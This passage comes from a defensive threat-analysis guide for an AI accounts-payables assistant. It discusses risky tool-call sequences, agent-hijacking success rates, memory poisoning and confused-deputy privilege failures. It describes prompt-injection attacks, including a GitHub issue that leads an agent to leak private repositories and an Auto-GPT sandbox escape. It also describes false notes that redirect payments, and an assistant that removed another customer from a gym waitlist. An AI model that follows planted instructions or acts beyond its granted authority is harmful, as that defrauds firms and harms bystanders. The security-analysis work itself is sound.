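A leak of confidential data is harder to define. One definition could be an email that contains text from a contract and goes to someone other than the supplier concerned. Text matching would catch a copied paragraph but could miss prices that the model restates in its own words. A stricter definition treats any email to anyone other than that supplier as unsafe once the run has opened the contract. This is easy to test but also blocks some harmless messages, such as a payment date sent to a second supplier later in the same run. The firm could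 avoid many of these false alarms by handling one supplier per run.

### Counting the pairs

The rule about contracts depends on two calls, a search and an email, that are each harmless alone. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, followed the same pattern. An analyst can look for such pairs systematically because the payables assistant has few tools.

Six tools give 36 ordered pairs: 30 of two different tools, and six of one tool called twice.

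| Pairs | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Second call is read_mail or search_files | 12 | Drop, because reading changes nothing outside the run |
| Other pairs that include write_memory | 9 | Set aside for memory poisoning, because a note takes effect only in later runs |
| Any danger is present in one of the two calls by itself | 12 | Check the calls singly |
| Both calls are safe alone and can be unsafe together | 3 | Write a rule for the pair |

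The three pairs in the last row are:

- search_files, then send_email: a contract reaches someone who should not have it (H2).
- read_mail, then send_email: one supplier's prices reach another supplier (H2).
- schedule_payment, then schedule_payment: the firm pays one invoice twice (H5).

If payments can carry a reference text, the two reading tools followed by schedule_payment join the list, which makes five.

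In the third row, the pair update_vendor followed by schedule_payment is easy to misjudge. It can defeat a comparison with the supplier's record, but the first call is already unsafe because staff haven't verified the new details (H3), so checking that call is enough.

Many other calls may come between the two calls in a pair, so the software that enforces the email rules has to keep a list of everything the run has read. A list for a single run isn't enough to catch double payments, because the first payment may date from a run in March and the second from a run in June. The rule for double payments therefore has to use the payment schedule itself.

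The six tools also allow 216 ordered sequences of three calls, some of which defeat a rule written for pairs. For example, the assistant could open a contract, change the supplier's contact address with update_vendor and then email the contract to the new address, so that the recipient appears to be the right supplier. As with bank details, the remedy is to store verified addresses where the assistant can't change them. For longer sequences, an automated search like the one Doshi and colleagues ran on their calendar agent is more practical than a table.

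### Code execution as an open-ended tool

This counting assumes that an analyst can say what each tool does, an assumption that fails for a tool that runs code. OWASP's T11 covers attackers who exploit an agent's ability to generate and execute code. ASI05 also includes unsafe code that no attacker requested. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as agents running unsafe code or commands without proper isolation or review. MITRE puts command interpreters under its general technique for tool invocation.

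Suppose the firm adds a seventh tool, run_script, so that the assistant can compare bank statements with its payments. This adds 13 ordered pairs, for a total of 49, but a single script could search the files and send out what it finds, and software that inspects sequences of calls would record only one call to run_script. A script could also do things that the other six tools can't, such as delete a log.

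The analyst can't list every unsafe script, so the entries list what a script can reach. In one unsafe action, the assistant calls run_script while the script can both read confidential files and connect to an outside address (H2). Similar entries cover access to the payment software (H1) and permission to write to supplier records (H3). Each entry becomes a constraint, which the firm can test by running a harmless script that attempts the prohibited access.

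OWASP recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what code can affect, along with manual review of generated code that has elevated privileges. A sandbox can also fail. Sotiropoulos describes a test on Auto-GPT, an early agent, in which a web page led the agent to run an attacker's script inside a container. Configuration errors then let the script escape to the host machine. For the payables firm, a narrower tool would be safer than a better sandbox. A compare_statement tool that accepts a month and returns the differences would be enough, and would have a single row in the grid.

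The same problem can occur without code, because a tool that accepts free-text requests, like the one for cleaning out old items, also has an open-ended set of actions. OWASP's boundary between T2 and T11 is also unclear. One T2 scenario ends in a malicious shell command, and in one T11 scenario an email agent leaks messages because of ambiguous language.

### How often agents are hijacked

Agent hijacking is an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task. The US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported tests of it in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools from ETH Zurich. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a legitimate task and came across data containing instructions for a different one. The attack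 succeeded if the agent completed the second task.

The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on those other tasks. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three environments.

CAISI also measured five harmful tasks separately, because an average would not show how the tasks differ in success rate and damage. Running a malicious script, which often succeeded, matters much more than sending a harmless email to a stranger. The average success rate across the five tasks was 57% on one attempt and 80% within 25 attempts.

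That model dates from 2024, and newer ones do far better. The table gives results for Anthropic's models from several tests.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five CAISI tasks | 57% | 80% within 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200, or 57.1% with safeguards |
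| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 1,804 competition attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's report on that model's February 2026 system card. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5's result as the best yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. By late July, Opus 5 had beaten it, by 2.0% to 2.6%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* also reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

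The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had a different design. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current work, as in T2. In most scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened, which matters to a payables team that relies on the assistant's answers. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts.

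### What an analyst can do with a rate

A hijacking rate depends on the test as well as the model. Opus 4.5's rate is 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on Gray Swan's benchmark. One likely reason is that the competition counted all participants' failed experiments, while the benchmark used attacks that were already strong. For Opus 4.6, the gap between the rates for coding and for a graphical interface is even larger. A firm that wants a figure for its own assistant should choose the test closest to its tools.

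An analyst also cannot calculate the success rate over repeated attempts from the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts, but the measured figure is 63%. Attacks probably succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, but if those were a random sample of all such scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level.

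The rates also don't measure how often a firm will suffer a loss. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. Suppose the payables mailbox receives 300 hostile emails a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, the firm would expect about one successful hijacking every three years, and at 4.7%, about 14 a year. Even these estimates are unreliable, because attackers reuse what works, and one effective text sent 300 times could produce many successes in a week.

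A low hijacking rate therefore doesn't justify removing an unsafe action from the analysis, since the action can also result from an unrelated error, such as a mistyped account number. The rates are more useful for comparing models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that beat robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the payables firm switches to a cheaper and less robust model, attackers may already have texts that work on it.

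The firm can get better evidence by testing its own assistant. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a suitable design. Gray Swan collected 85 records of real agent runs, inserted an injection into each at a point an outsider could reach, and replayed the run from there on the model under test. The report advises caution in comparing models because the automated attacker that wrote the injections had trained against Claude models, and because a replayed run can behave unexpectedly on a different model.

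The payables team could replay its own runs in a copy of the system with no connection to the bank, and use the contexts from its grid to decide what counts as a success. It should also test short fields, such as the description of a bank transfer, which carried the injection in the Bunq test. Gray Swan used only places that could hold text of any length, which would exclude that field.

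## Memory poisoning entries

With memory poisoning, the agent may act on planted content in a later run, days or weeks afterwards, so replaying single runs can't reveal the attack. For the payables assistant, the planted content would be a note saved through write_memory. An ordinary mistake can produce the same note, so the analysis has to cover both attacks and mistakes.

### Three entries with different boundaries

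T1 covers short-term and long-term memory. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule until a travel agent's memory lists chartered flights as free. In another, the attacker spreads a privilege escalation attempt across several sessions, so the agent never has the whole pattern in its input. The second attack depends on what the agent forgets, so a search for false entries would find nothing.

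ASI06 concerns agents that carry untrusted input forward. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) gives the example of MemoryTrap, a vulnerability in the coding agent Claude Code that could turn a routine developer workflow into persistent prompt injection. *OWASP ASI06*, a summary by the vendor PointGuard AI, also lists poisoned document indexes, context shared by several users, and slow drift from many small falsehoods.

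MITRE ATLAS divides AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) by how long the effect lasts. *Memory* (AML.T0080.000) covers changes that persist into future sessions, and *Thread* (AML.T0080.001) covers instructions that affect the rest of one chat thread. A thread can continue over several sessions, and if several people share it, one person's message can change how the agent treats the others. A forged contract in the file store fits neither sub-technique, because ATLAS puts planted documents under AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). In OWASP's Top 10, the same contract could count as ASI06.

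### Who can write to each store

| Store | How long content lasts | Who can write to it in the payables assistant | Closest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one run | Until the run ends | Staff, suppliers and anyone else who can email the mailbox | T1; AML.T0080.001 if the run is part of a longer thread |
| Stored memory | Until someone deletes it | The assistant, and indirectly anyone whose text enters a run | T1, ASI06, AML.T0080.000 |
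| Shared memory | Until someone deletes it | The same people, through any user's run | T1, ASI06 |
| Retrieved documents | Until someone removes the file | Staff, and suppliers whose documents the firm files | ASI06, AML.T0099 |

The assistant's notes are shared memory in practice, because all the payables staff use one assistant with one set of notes. A note written during one employee's run can cause a wrong payment during a colleague's run.

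Staff have to clean up a poisoned note differently from a poisoned document. MITRE explains that in Zenity's August 2024 exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the false bank details came from an email that Copilot had copied into a searchable database. Removing the email from the database would have solved the problem. If the payables assistant had read the same email and saved a note, the note would remain after staff deleted the email.

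An attacker doesn't need direct access to memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which outside text can end up there:

- The text tells the agent to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and the text looks useful.
- Software summarises a long session and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a completed task into a procedure for later use.

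The first two would go through write_memory. The third wouldn't, because other software writes the summary, so a check on the assistant's tool calls would miss it. If the firm introduces such summaries, the control structure needs to include the software that writes them. In June, Microsoft (2026) pointed out that memory changes usually happen separately from the user's conversation, so the user may not be there to approve them.

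### Following one false account number

A false note in memory corrupts the assistant's process model, so the assistant may choose a command that would be right only if the note were true. A planted rule, such as one to copy all correspondence to an outside address, works more like goal manipulation (T6).

Suppose a fraudster writes to the payables mailbox in a supplier's name.

| Date | Stage | What happens |
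|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Writing | During a run for one employee, the assistant reads the forged email and calls write_memory |
| 3 to 17 March | Storage | The note gives a "new account" for the supplier and doesn't mention the email |
| 17 March | Recall | A genuine invoice arrives, and software adds the note to the input of a colleague's run |
| 17 March | Unsafe action | The assistant calls schedule_payment with the account number from the note |
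| 17 March | Hazard | A payment is on the schedule to an account the supplier did not give (H1) |
| 31 March | Loss | The payment software sends the money (L1), and the real supplier goes unpaid (L4) |

The second employee has little reason to be suspicious on 17 March. The invoice, the supplier and the amount are all genuine. If the employee notices that the invoice shows a different account, the assistant can truthfully answer that it has a note about a change of bank. The forged email is two weeks old and appeared only in someone else's run.

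Payment software that checks the account number against details verified by staff would stop this payment, wherever the number came from. But the note would remain and could lead the assistant to change the supplier's record the following week.

### Changes to the grid and the control structure

The call on 3 March is an unsafe action in its own right, because the assistant saved bank details that staff had not yet verified. The grid already has a cell for it. The call matters even though no money moves that day, because it is the last point at which the claim and the email are in the same place. A simple constraint is that notes must not contain account numbers. Software can recognise the format and reject the call, and the assistant then has to fetch the number from the verified record each time.

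Failing to correct a false note is also unsafe. The grid leaves the "Not given" cell for write_memory empty, on the grounds that nothing the firm relies on exists only in a note. That reason fails once a false note exists. If staff reject the new bank details on 10 March, the firm relies on the assistant to stop using them. The cell should therefore contain the unsafe action "the assistant does not correct a note after staff have found it to be false" (H1, H3), which brings the number of filled cells to ten.

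Writing down this omission exposes a design problem. The write_memory tool can only add notes, so a correction would leave the false note in place, and a later run might receive either one. The firm needs a command for deleting notes. Only staff should be able to use it, because the assistant could follow an attacker's instruction to delete a correct note. Staff also need a list of the notes, which nobody in the current control structure receives.

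Memory also weakens the rule that blocks emails to outsiders after a run has opened a contract, because that rule applies to one run at a time. One run could open a contract and save the prices in a note, and a run the next month could email those prices to another supplier (H2) without opening the contract. The note therefore has to record its source, and a run that receives the note should count as having opened that source. Microsoft likewise recommends establishing an entry's origin before storing it.

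### How exposure grows with time

A forged invoice usually affects one payment. A false note can affect every payment for which the software recalls it, until someone finds it:

affected payments = payments per day × share that recall the note × days until discovery

If the assistant schedules 40 payments a day and retrieves the false note for 3% of them, the note affects 1.2 payments a day. If staff find it after 10 working days, it will have affected 40 × 0.03 × 10 = 12 payments.

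| Working days until discovery | Affected payments |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 30 | 36 |
| 90 | 108 |

With a limit of 20,000 euros per payment, 12 payments could total 240,000 euros, though staff may still be able to cancel some of them.

Discovery time is the part of this formula the firm can most easily change. If staff review new notes every five working days, a false note waits two and a half days on average and affects about three payments. If nobody reviews them, the first warning may be a supplier's complaint about an overdue invoice, perhaps after 30 days and 36 payments.

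The 3% figure is high for a note about one average supplier. With 1,200 suppliers and 40 payments a day, the average supplier receives one payment every 30 working days, or less than 0.1% of the total. A note about such a supplier would probably affect no payments in 10 days, but it could also go unnoticed for months. To affect 3% of payments, a note would have to concern a very large supplier or apply to many suppliers, such as a false rule that all foreign payments go through a particular account. Short tests can miss even a note like that. If each payment independently has a 3% chance of triggering the note's recall, there is about a 30% chance that none of the first day's 40 payments will.

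An agent can also recall a note without acting on it, so the 12 affected payments are an upper limit on the number of wrong ones. Experiments give some idea of how often agents act on the notes they recall.

### Experiments on memory attacks

Dash and colleagues note that AgentPoison, an early attack from 2024, required direct access to the agent's memory. Zombie Agents, another early attack, used malicious web pages, a more realistic route. But *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which a memory that removes duplicates would prevent. Memories that keep only selected content are another obstacle, and *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive that selection.

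In three experiments from 2026, the attacker has roughly the same access as someone who can email the payables mailbox. They can put text where the agent will read it, but can't open the memory or take part in later sessions.

| Experiment | Design | Attacks that reached memory | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, May | Six models; 200 attacks aimed at the agent's actions | 6.5% to 97% | 3% to 66% of attacks succeeded from start to finish if the later task was related, 0% to 5% if it wasn't |
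| Dash and colleagues, June | Two agents running on one model; 3,240 test cases | 34% and 67% | 17% and 65% of stored entries influenced a later session |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Five memory systems, already holding about 50 harmless sessions | 48% to 100% | The agent carried out the attacker's aim in 0% to 5.3% of later tasks |

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid the attack in a document and separately measured how often false memories were stored, recalled and acted on. In the tests aimed at actions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest false memories and GPT-5.4 the most. The system recalled a false memory 94% to 98% of the time when the later task was related to it, compared with 13% to 18% for unrelated tasks. Models then acted on a recalled memory in 60% to 89% of the related tasks. The results for related tasks apply to a false account number,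 because it matters only when the assistant handles that supplier's invoice. They suggest that between 7 and 11 of the 12 affected payments would be wrong.

These rates come from strong attacks, in which Pulipaka and colleagues used one language model to write and revise the malicious text and another to criticise it. A simpler attack, a fake user review, reached memory in at most 3% of the tests on GPT-5.4. Stricter instructions to the assistant helped a great deal, but attacks adapted to them raised the storage rate on Kimi-K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6% in tests aimed at the model's general behaviour.

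Dash and colleagues' results show that memory design strongly affects how many false facts an agent stores. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on the same model. HERMES saves information more readily and loads its memory into every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to. HERMES stored 65% of false facts written to look like ordinary information, and OpenClaw stored 8%.

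The best prompt injection filter in the study caught 84% of attacks that contained suspicious patterns such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that resembled normal content. An email giving a new account number is normal content for a payables mailbox, so the firm shouldn't rely on a mail filter to catch a false one. A weakness of the study is that it delivered emails as labelled blocks of text rather than through a mail tool.

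In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added malicious text to one tool result and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In sequences confined to one kind of work, with memory empty at the start, their strongest attacks affected 9% to 46% of later tasks. The rates were much lower in mixed sequences that began with a full memory, because the false entry competed with many others. Even so, attacks on one memory system, Memora, succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences, although they affected only 5.3% of tasks. Another system, Letta, went from the highest rate to zero. The payables firm should therefore test with its own notes loaded, since an empty memory could give a very misleading result.

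Yang and colleagues also found that false entries spread. An agent that acts on a false entry may save a record of what it did, and that record becomes another false entry. In the memory system A-MEM, 63% of the recalls that followed the strongest attacks included a later copy or rewritten version of the false entry. Staff who delete a false entry should also search for entries that came from it.

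Models newer than the ones in these experiments are much better at resisting hijacking. But a false fact contains no instruction for a model to reject, so it isn't clear that models will improve as much at resisting false facts.

### Attempts by real businesses

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts to poison the memory of AI assistants outside the laboratory. Over 60 days, its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different memory-poisoning prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt containing a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

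Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and none involved criminals. Free software for building such buttons was marketed as a way to appear more often in AI answers. The study is good evidence that people try this, but it didn't report how many attempts changed an assistant's memory. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot.

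An analyst who cites this finding should use AML.T0080.000, as Microsoft's table does. Microsoft's text gives the name "Memory Poisoning" to the parent technique, AML.T0080.

The payables assistant is exposed to this method only if it accepts requests through links. The motive is more relevant, because it widens the range of people who might plant a note. A genuine supplier could use a line in its emails to ask AI assistants to remember that its invoices come first. If the assistant complied, other suppliers' invoices might fall due with no payment scheduled (H4).

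### False notes without an attacker

Some notes are true when the assistant saves them and become false later. A supplier might change banks in June while a note from January still gives the old account. An employee might ask the assistant to hold a supplier's invoices until Friday, and the assistant might save the request without the end date. The first note leads to H1 and the second to H4. Microsoft recommends checking retrieved memories for freshness before using them. An expiry date would release the held invoices, but it helps less with bank details, which can change the day after the assistant saves them.

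T5, cascading hallucinations, covers false information that an agent produces and then reinforces. OWASP says a single agent can do this through reflection, self-criticism or memory. But all four T5 scenarios start with an attacker, so an analyst who uses T5 for accidental errors should cite the explanation in the threat model chapter, which doesn't require an attacker.

In the payables assistant, such an error could grow as follows:

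1. The assistant copies a freight company's account number from the second page of a supplier's invoice and saves it as the supplier's.
2. A later run uses the note to schedule a payment. The payment software checks only the amount and accepts it.
3. The assistant saves a second note, which records a successful payment to that account.
4. The next run receives two notes that agree, and the assistant trusts them over the correct number on a new invoice.

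The second note adds no evidence that the account is the supplier's. Dash and colleagues describe a similar loop in HERMES. When HERMES revises its procedures, it treats any step that ran without an error as validated. OWASP recommends checking new knowledge against trusted sources before storing it. For bank details, the only trusted source is the staff's own verification with the supplier.

The copied freight account and the forged email are separate causal scenarios for the same unsafe action, a write_memory call with unverified bank details. The rule against storing account numbers in notes covers both scenarios.

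## Privilege compromise and confused-deputy entries

A forged invoice or a false note can lead the payables assistant to request a harmful payment, but the payment goes through only because the service account has the authority to make it. Three threat entries concern that authority: T3 (privilege compromise), T9 (identity spoofing) and ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse). Each covers several failures that need different controls. The idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone leads into using its own authority on their behalf, helps to distinguish these failures.

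### From Hardy's compiler to agents

The term comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to any file in its home directory so that it could record usage statistics, but that directory also held the billing records. One customer entered the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission.

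Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and Tymshare. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some people had a right to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

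In OWASP's version, the deputy is an agent with higher privileges than its user, and someone tricks it into actions that the user has no right to perform, such as running database queries for an attacker who couldn't run them directly. Unlike the compiler, an agent may also act on text that didn't come from a user. A stranger who emails the payables mailbox has no authority in the firm, yet the email enters the same input as a clerk's request. The theft from the Grok wallet worked the same way.

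### Four failures of authority

An analyst can separate the failures by comparing what an account can do with what the firm approved and what the work needs.

| Failure | How to recognise it | OWASP's scenario | In the payables assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess authority granted | The firm approved the permissions, but they exceed what the requester or the work needs | T3: an attacker uses an agent's access to several systems to get from HR data to Finance data | The account can pay 20,000 euros at the request of a clerk who may pay 1,000 |
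| Authority gained | The account has permissions that the firm did not approve | T3: an attacker gets an agent to take on temporary administrator rights and keeps them through a misconfiguration | The limit stays at 50,000 euros after one urgent payment |
| Authority borrowed from a user | The agent works with a user's authority while someone else's text directs it | T9: hidden instructions make an agent send malicious emails in a user's name | A run under the finance director's login follows a supplier's email |
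| Identity stolen | The call does not come from the agent | T9: an attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage | A stranger logs in to the payment software with the service account's key |

The first three failures can produce a confused deputy, but the fourth can't, because the thief uses the authority directly. Better resistance to prompt injection would therefore not stop a thief from using a stolen key.

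ASI03 spans all four. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention only leaked credentials. SecureFlag, a training company, also lists credentials left in memory, permissions that change partway through a task, and delegation between agents. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI03 Explained* adds agents that use one identity for several users. The payables assistant is designed this way, with every employee's request reaching the payment software under the same service account.

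### Calculating the authority behind a call

A usable definition is that the authority for a call is whatever the requester, the agent and the current task all allow:

authority for a call = requester's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ task's authority

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between the terms. For an amount of money, the overlap is the lowest of the three limits. OWASP covers the first two terms by recommending that developers limit an agent's permissions and check whether the user who submits a prompt may request the action. The third term covers the purpose of the current run, such as paying one approved invoice to one verified account.

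Suppose a clerk may pay up to 1,000 euros, a manager up to 50,000 and the service account up to 20,000. The payment software currently checks only the service account's limit.

| Request | Requester | Agent | Task | Authority for the call | Result today | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk asks the assistant to pay an invoice of 800 euros | 1,000 | 20,000 | 800 | 800 | Accept | Accept |
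| The clerk asks it to pay an invoice of 15,000 euros | 1,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 | Accept | Reject |
| The manager asks it to pay the same invoice | 50,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | Accept | Accept |
| A supplier's email asks for 15,000 euros while the assistant is summarising the mailbox | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | Accept | Reject |

In the last row, the requester is whoever wrote the email, and that person has no authority to order a payment. But the payment software can't detect whose words led to a tool call. If the clerk asked for the summary, the software has a record only of the clerk starting the run, so it would apply the clerk's limit of 1,000 euros. That limit would still block a payment of 15,000 euros, but a payment of 900 euros would be within both the clerk's limit and the service account's. Only the task term would block the smaller payment, because summarising a mailbox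 includes no payments.

Running the assistant under each employee's own login would solve only part of the problem. With the clerk's login, the assistant couldn't pay 15,000 euros, but it could still pay 900 euros to whoever wrote the email.

Software outside the model has to set what the model may do for a task before the model reads any email. If the model described its own task, an email could broaden that description and, with it, the model's permissions. Many of the assistant's runs begin when an invoice arrives, with no employee present. For these, the software can treat whoever approved the invoice as the person requesting the payment. It then takes the authority for the payment from that approval and uses the email only for information, such as an invoice number.

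This rule could be too strict in some cases. If Tymshare's compiler had needed the customer's permission for every call, it could not have recorded its statistics, because customers had no right to write to the statistics file. The payables clerk likewise has no right to edit the run log, but the software must record the clerk's runs. The firm can solve this by naming a requester for each kind of call, with the firm itself as the requester for log entries. Programmers should set these assignments in the code, because an email could lead a model to choose the firm's authority for a payment.

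### From authority failures to losses

Each failure leads to a loss by way of an unsafe action or, for a stolen identity, a command that the assistant never gave.

| Failure | Unsafe action | Hazard | Losses | Control for this cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess authority granted | The assistant schedules a payment of 15,000 euros for an invoice that only the clerk has approved | H5 | L1 | Check the requester's limit on each call |
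| Authority gained | The assistant schedules a payment of 45,000 euros to an account the supplier did not give | H1 | L1, L4 | Make every raised limit expire automatically |
| Authority borrowed from a user | The assistant changes a supplier's bank details before staff have verified the new ones | H3 | L1, L3, L4 | Check the task as well as the login |
| Identity stolen | None by the assistant: the payment software accepts a payment that the assistant never requested | H1 | L1, L4 | Replace keys often and restrict where they work |

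The first row depends on how the firm reads H5, in which the payments scheduled for an invoice total more than the approved amount. The clerk can't approve 15,000 euros, so the approved amount is zero until a manager signs. The firm should define "approved" as approved by someone whose limit covers the invoice.

None of the four failures is a loss in itself. If the clerk's invoice is genuine, the right supplier receives the right amount on time, and the firm loses nothing even though someone has broken a rule and the hazard has occurred.

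The same unsafe action can occur even when every permission is correct. Suppose an employee mistypes a supplier's account number while recording the verified details, and a manager then asks the assistant to pay the supplier's approved 15,000-euro invoice. The permissions of the requester, the agent and the task all allow the payment, but it goes to an account the supplier did not give (H1). Privilege failures therefore belong among the causal scenarios, alongside misuse within correct permissions (T2) and ordinary mistakes.

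Too little authority can also cause a loss. If the service account's key expires over a weekend and nobody renews it, approved invoices fall due with no payment scheduled (H4). T3, T9 and ASI03 cover attackers and excess access, so an analyst has to find this scenario by asking what happens when the assistant can't make a tool call.

### Credential techniques in hazard terms

MITRE ATLAS lists three techniques for collecting passwords and keys from agents: RAG Credential Harvesting, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration, and AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting. A stolen password isn't one of the firm's four losses, so the analyst has to trace how it could lead to one.

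With the two harvesting techniques, the path can include two hazards. The assistant finds a password in an old document and emails it to a stranger, which is H2 because the password is confidential. The stranger then logs in to the payment software and schedules a payment, which is H1. A control on outgoing email could break this path, but it wouldn't help if the attacker read the key directly from the assistant's configuration, because that involves no tool call.

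In either case, the administrator could replace the key in the time between the theft and the first false payment. The control structure has no command for this, so the firm should add one, which brings the number of commands to 14, along with the unsafe action "the administrator does not replace the key after an outsider has obtained it" (H1). The administrator also needs better feedback than a monthly total of payments, such as an alert about a login from an unfamiliar machine. In August 2025, according to Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03*, attackers with tokens stolen from the chatbot integration Salesloft Drift reached over 700 organisations in ten days, so a monthly total could come too late.

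### Agents that crossed a permission boundary

The best-documented case is *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025), a security firm's demonstration involving the official software that connects agents to GitHub. The test user had one public repository (a store for a project's files) and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem, or "issue", on a public repository, so the researchers posted an issue that contained hidden instructions for an agent.

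The user then asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could read. The pull request included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The agent's software asks for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

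The authority calculation shows which check was missing.

| Term | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Requester: the user | Reading and changing all of the user's repositories |
| Agent | The same, because the connecting software worked on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains |
| Task | Reading the issues in the public repository |

The user was authorized to open the private repositories, so a check on the user's permissions would not have detected the attack. A limit based on the task would have blocked the agent from opening a private repository and from creating a pull request.

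In the launch post for the Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues file this case under supply chain (ASI04). That is a poor fit because, according to Invariant Labs, the attack works with fully trusted tools and GitHub can't fix it by patching the server. An outsider wrote the poisoned issue, and the agent used borrowed authority to act on it. An analyst should also link the case to ASI03, and grade it as "demonstrated" rather than "realized" because the researchers attacked their own test account. Newer models might well ignore that issue, but an agent on the same account would still have access to every private repository.

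In August 2025, GitHub announced that it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one common way for credentials to leak, but it wouldn't have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad, because neither looks like a credential.

A boundary can also fail without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Its user wanted a place in a class but had no authority over other customers' places. A booking system that checked each call against the requester's authority would have blocked the removal, whatever the assistant's reasons were.

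### The agencies' guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), includes an invented scenario that closely resembles the payables assistant. A firm gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and evaluates the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection.

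In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to every file on the firm's devices. A malicious insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. As in Hardy's compiler example, the requester exploits a program's greater permissions, here through a plain-language request instead of a file name.

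Several recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners correspond to terms in the authority calculation:

- Verify identity and authorisation for each request, at a central point. A check at start-up can leave behind a stale permission that an attacker later uses.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and let them expire when the job is complete.
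- Give each agent its own cryptographic identity, so that a stolen key doesn't open the way to others.
- Prevent agents from changing their own privileges.
- Let designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and never the agent.

The agencies also recommend STPA and STPA-Sec for analysing agents. The agencies give no measurements of how much any of these controls reduces losses, so their advice rests on expert judgement and experience with older systems.

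An analyst who cites the guidance should note that the agencies use "privilege compromise" for any case in which an agent gains more access than its function needs, including through a configuration mistake, while OWASP's T3 requires an attacker. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that can schedule payments of 20,000 euros is hard to describe as low-risk, so a firm that deploys one anyway should record who accepted the risk and why.

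### Keeping authority outside the model

Two families of designs try to make an agent's authority independent of what its model decides.

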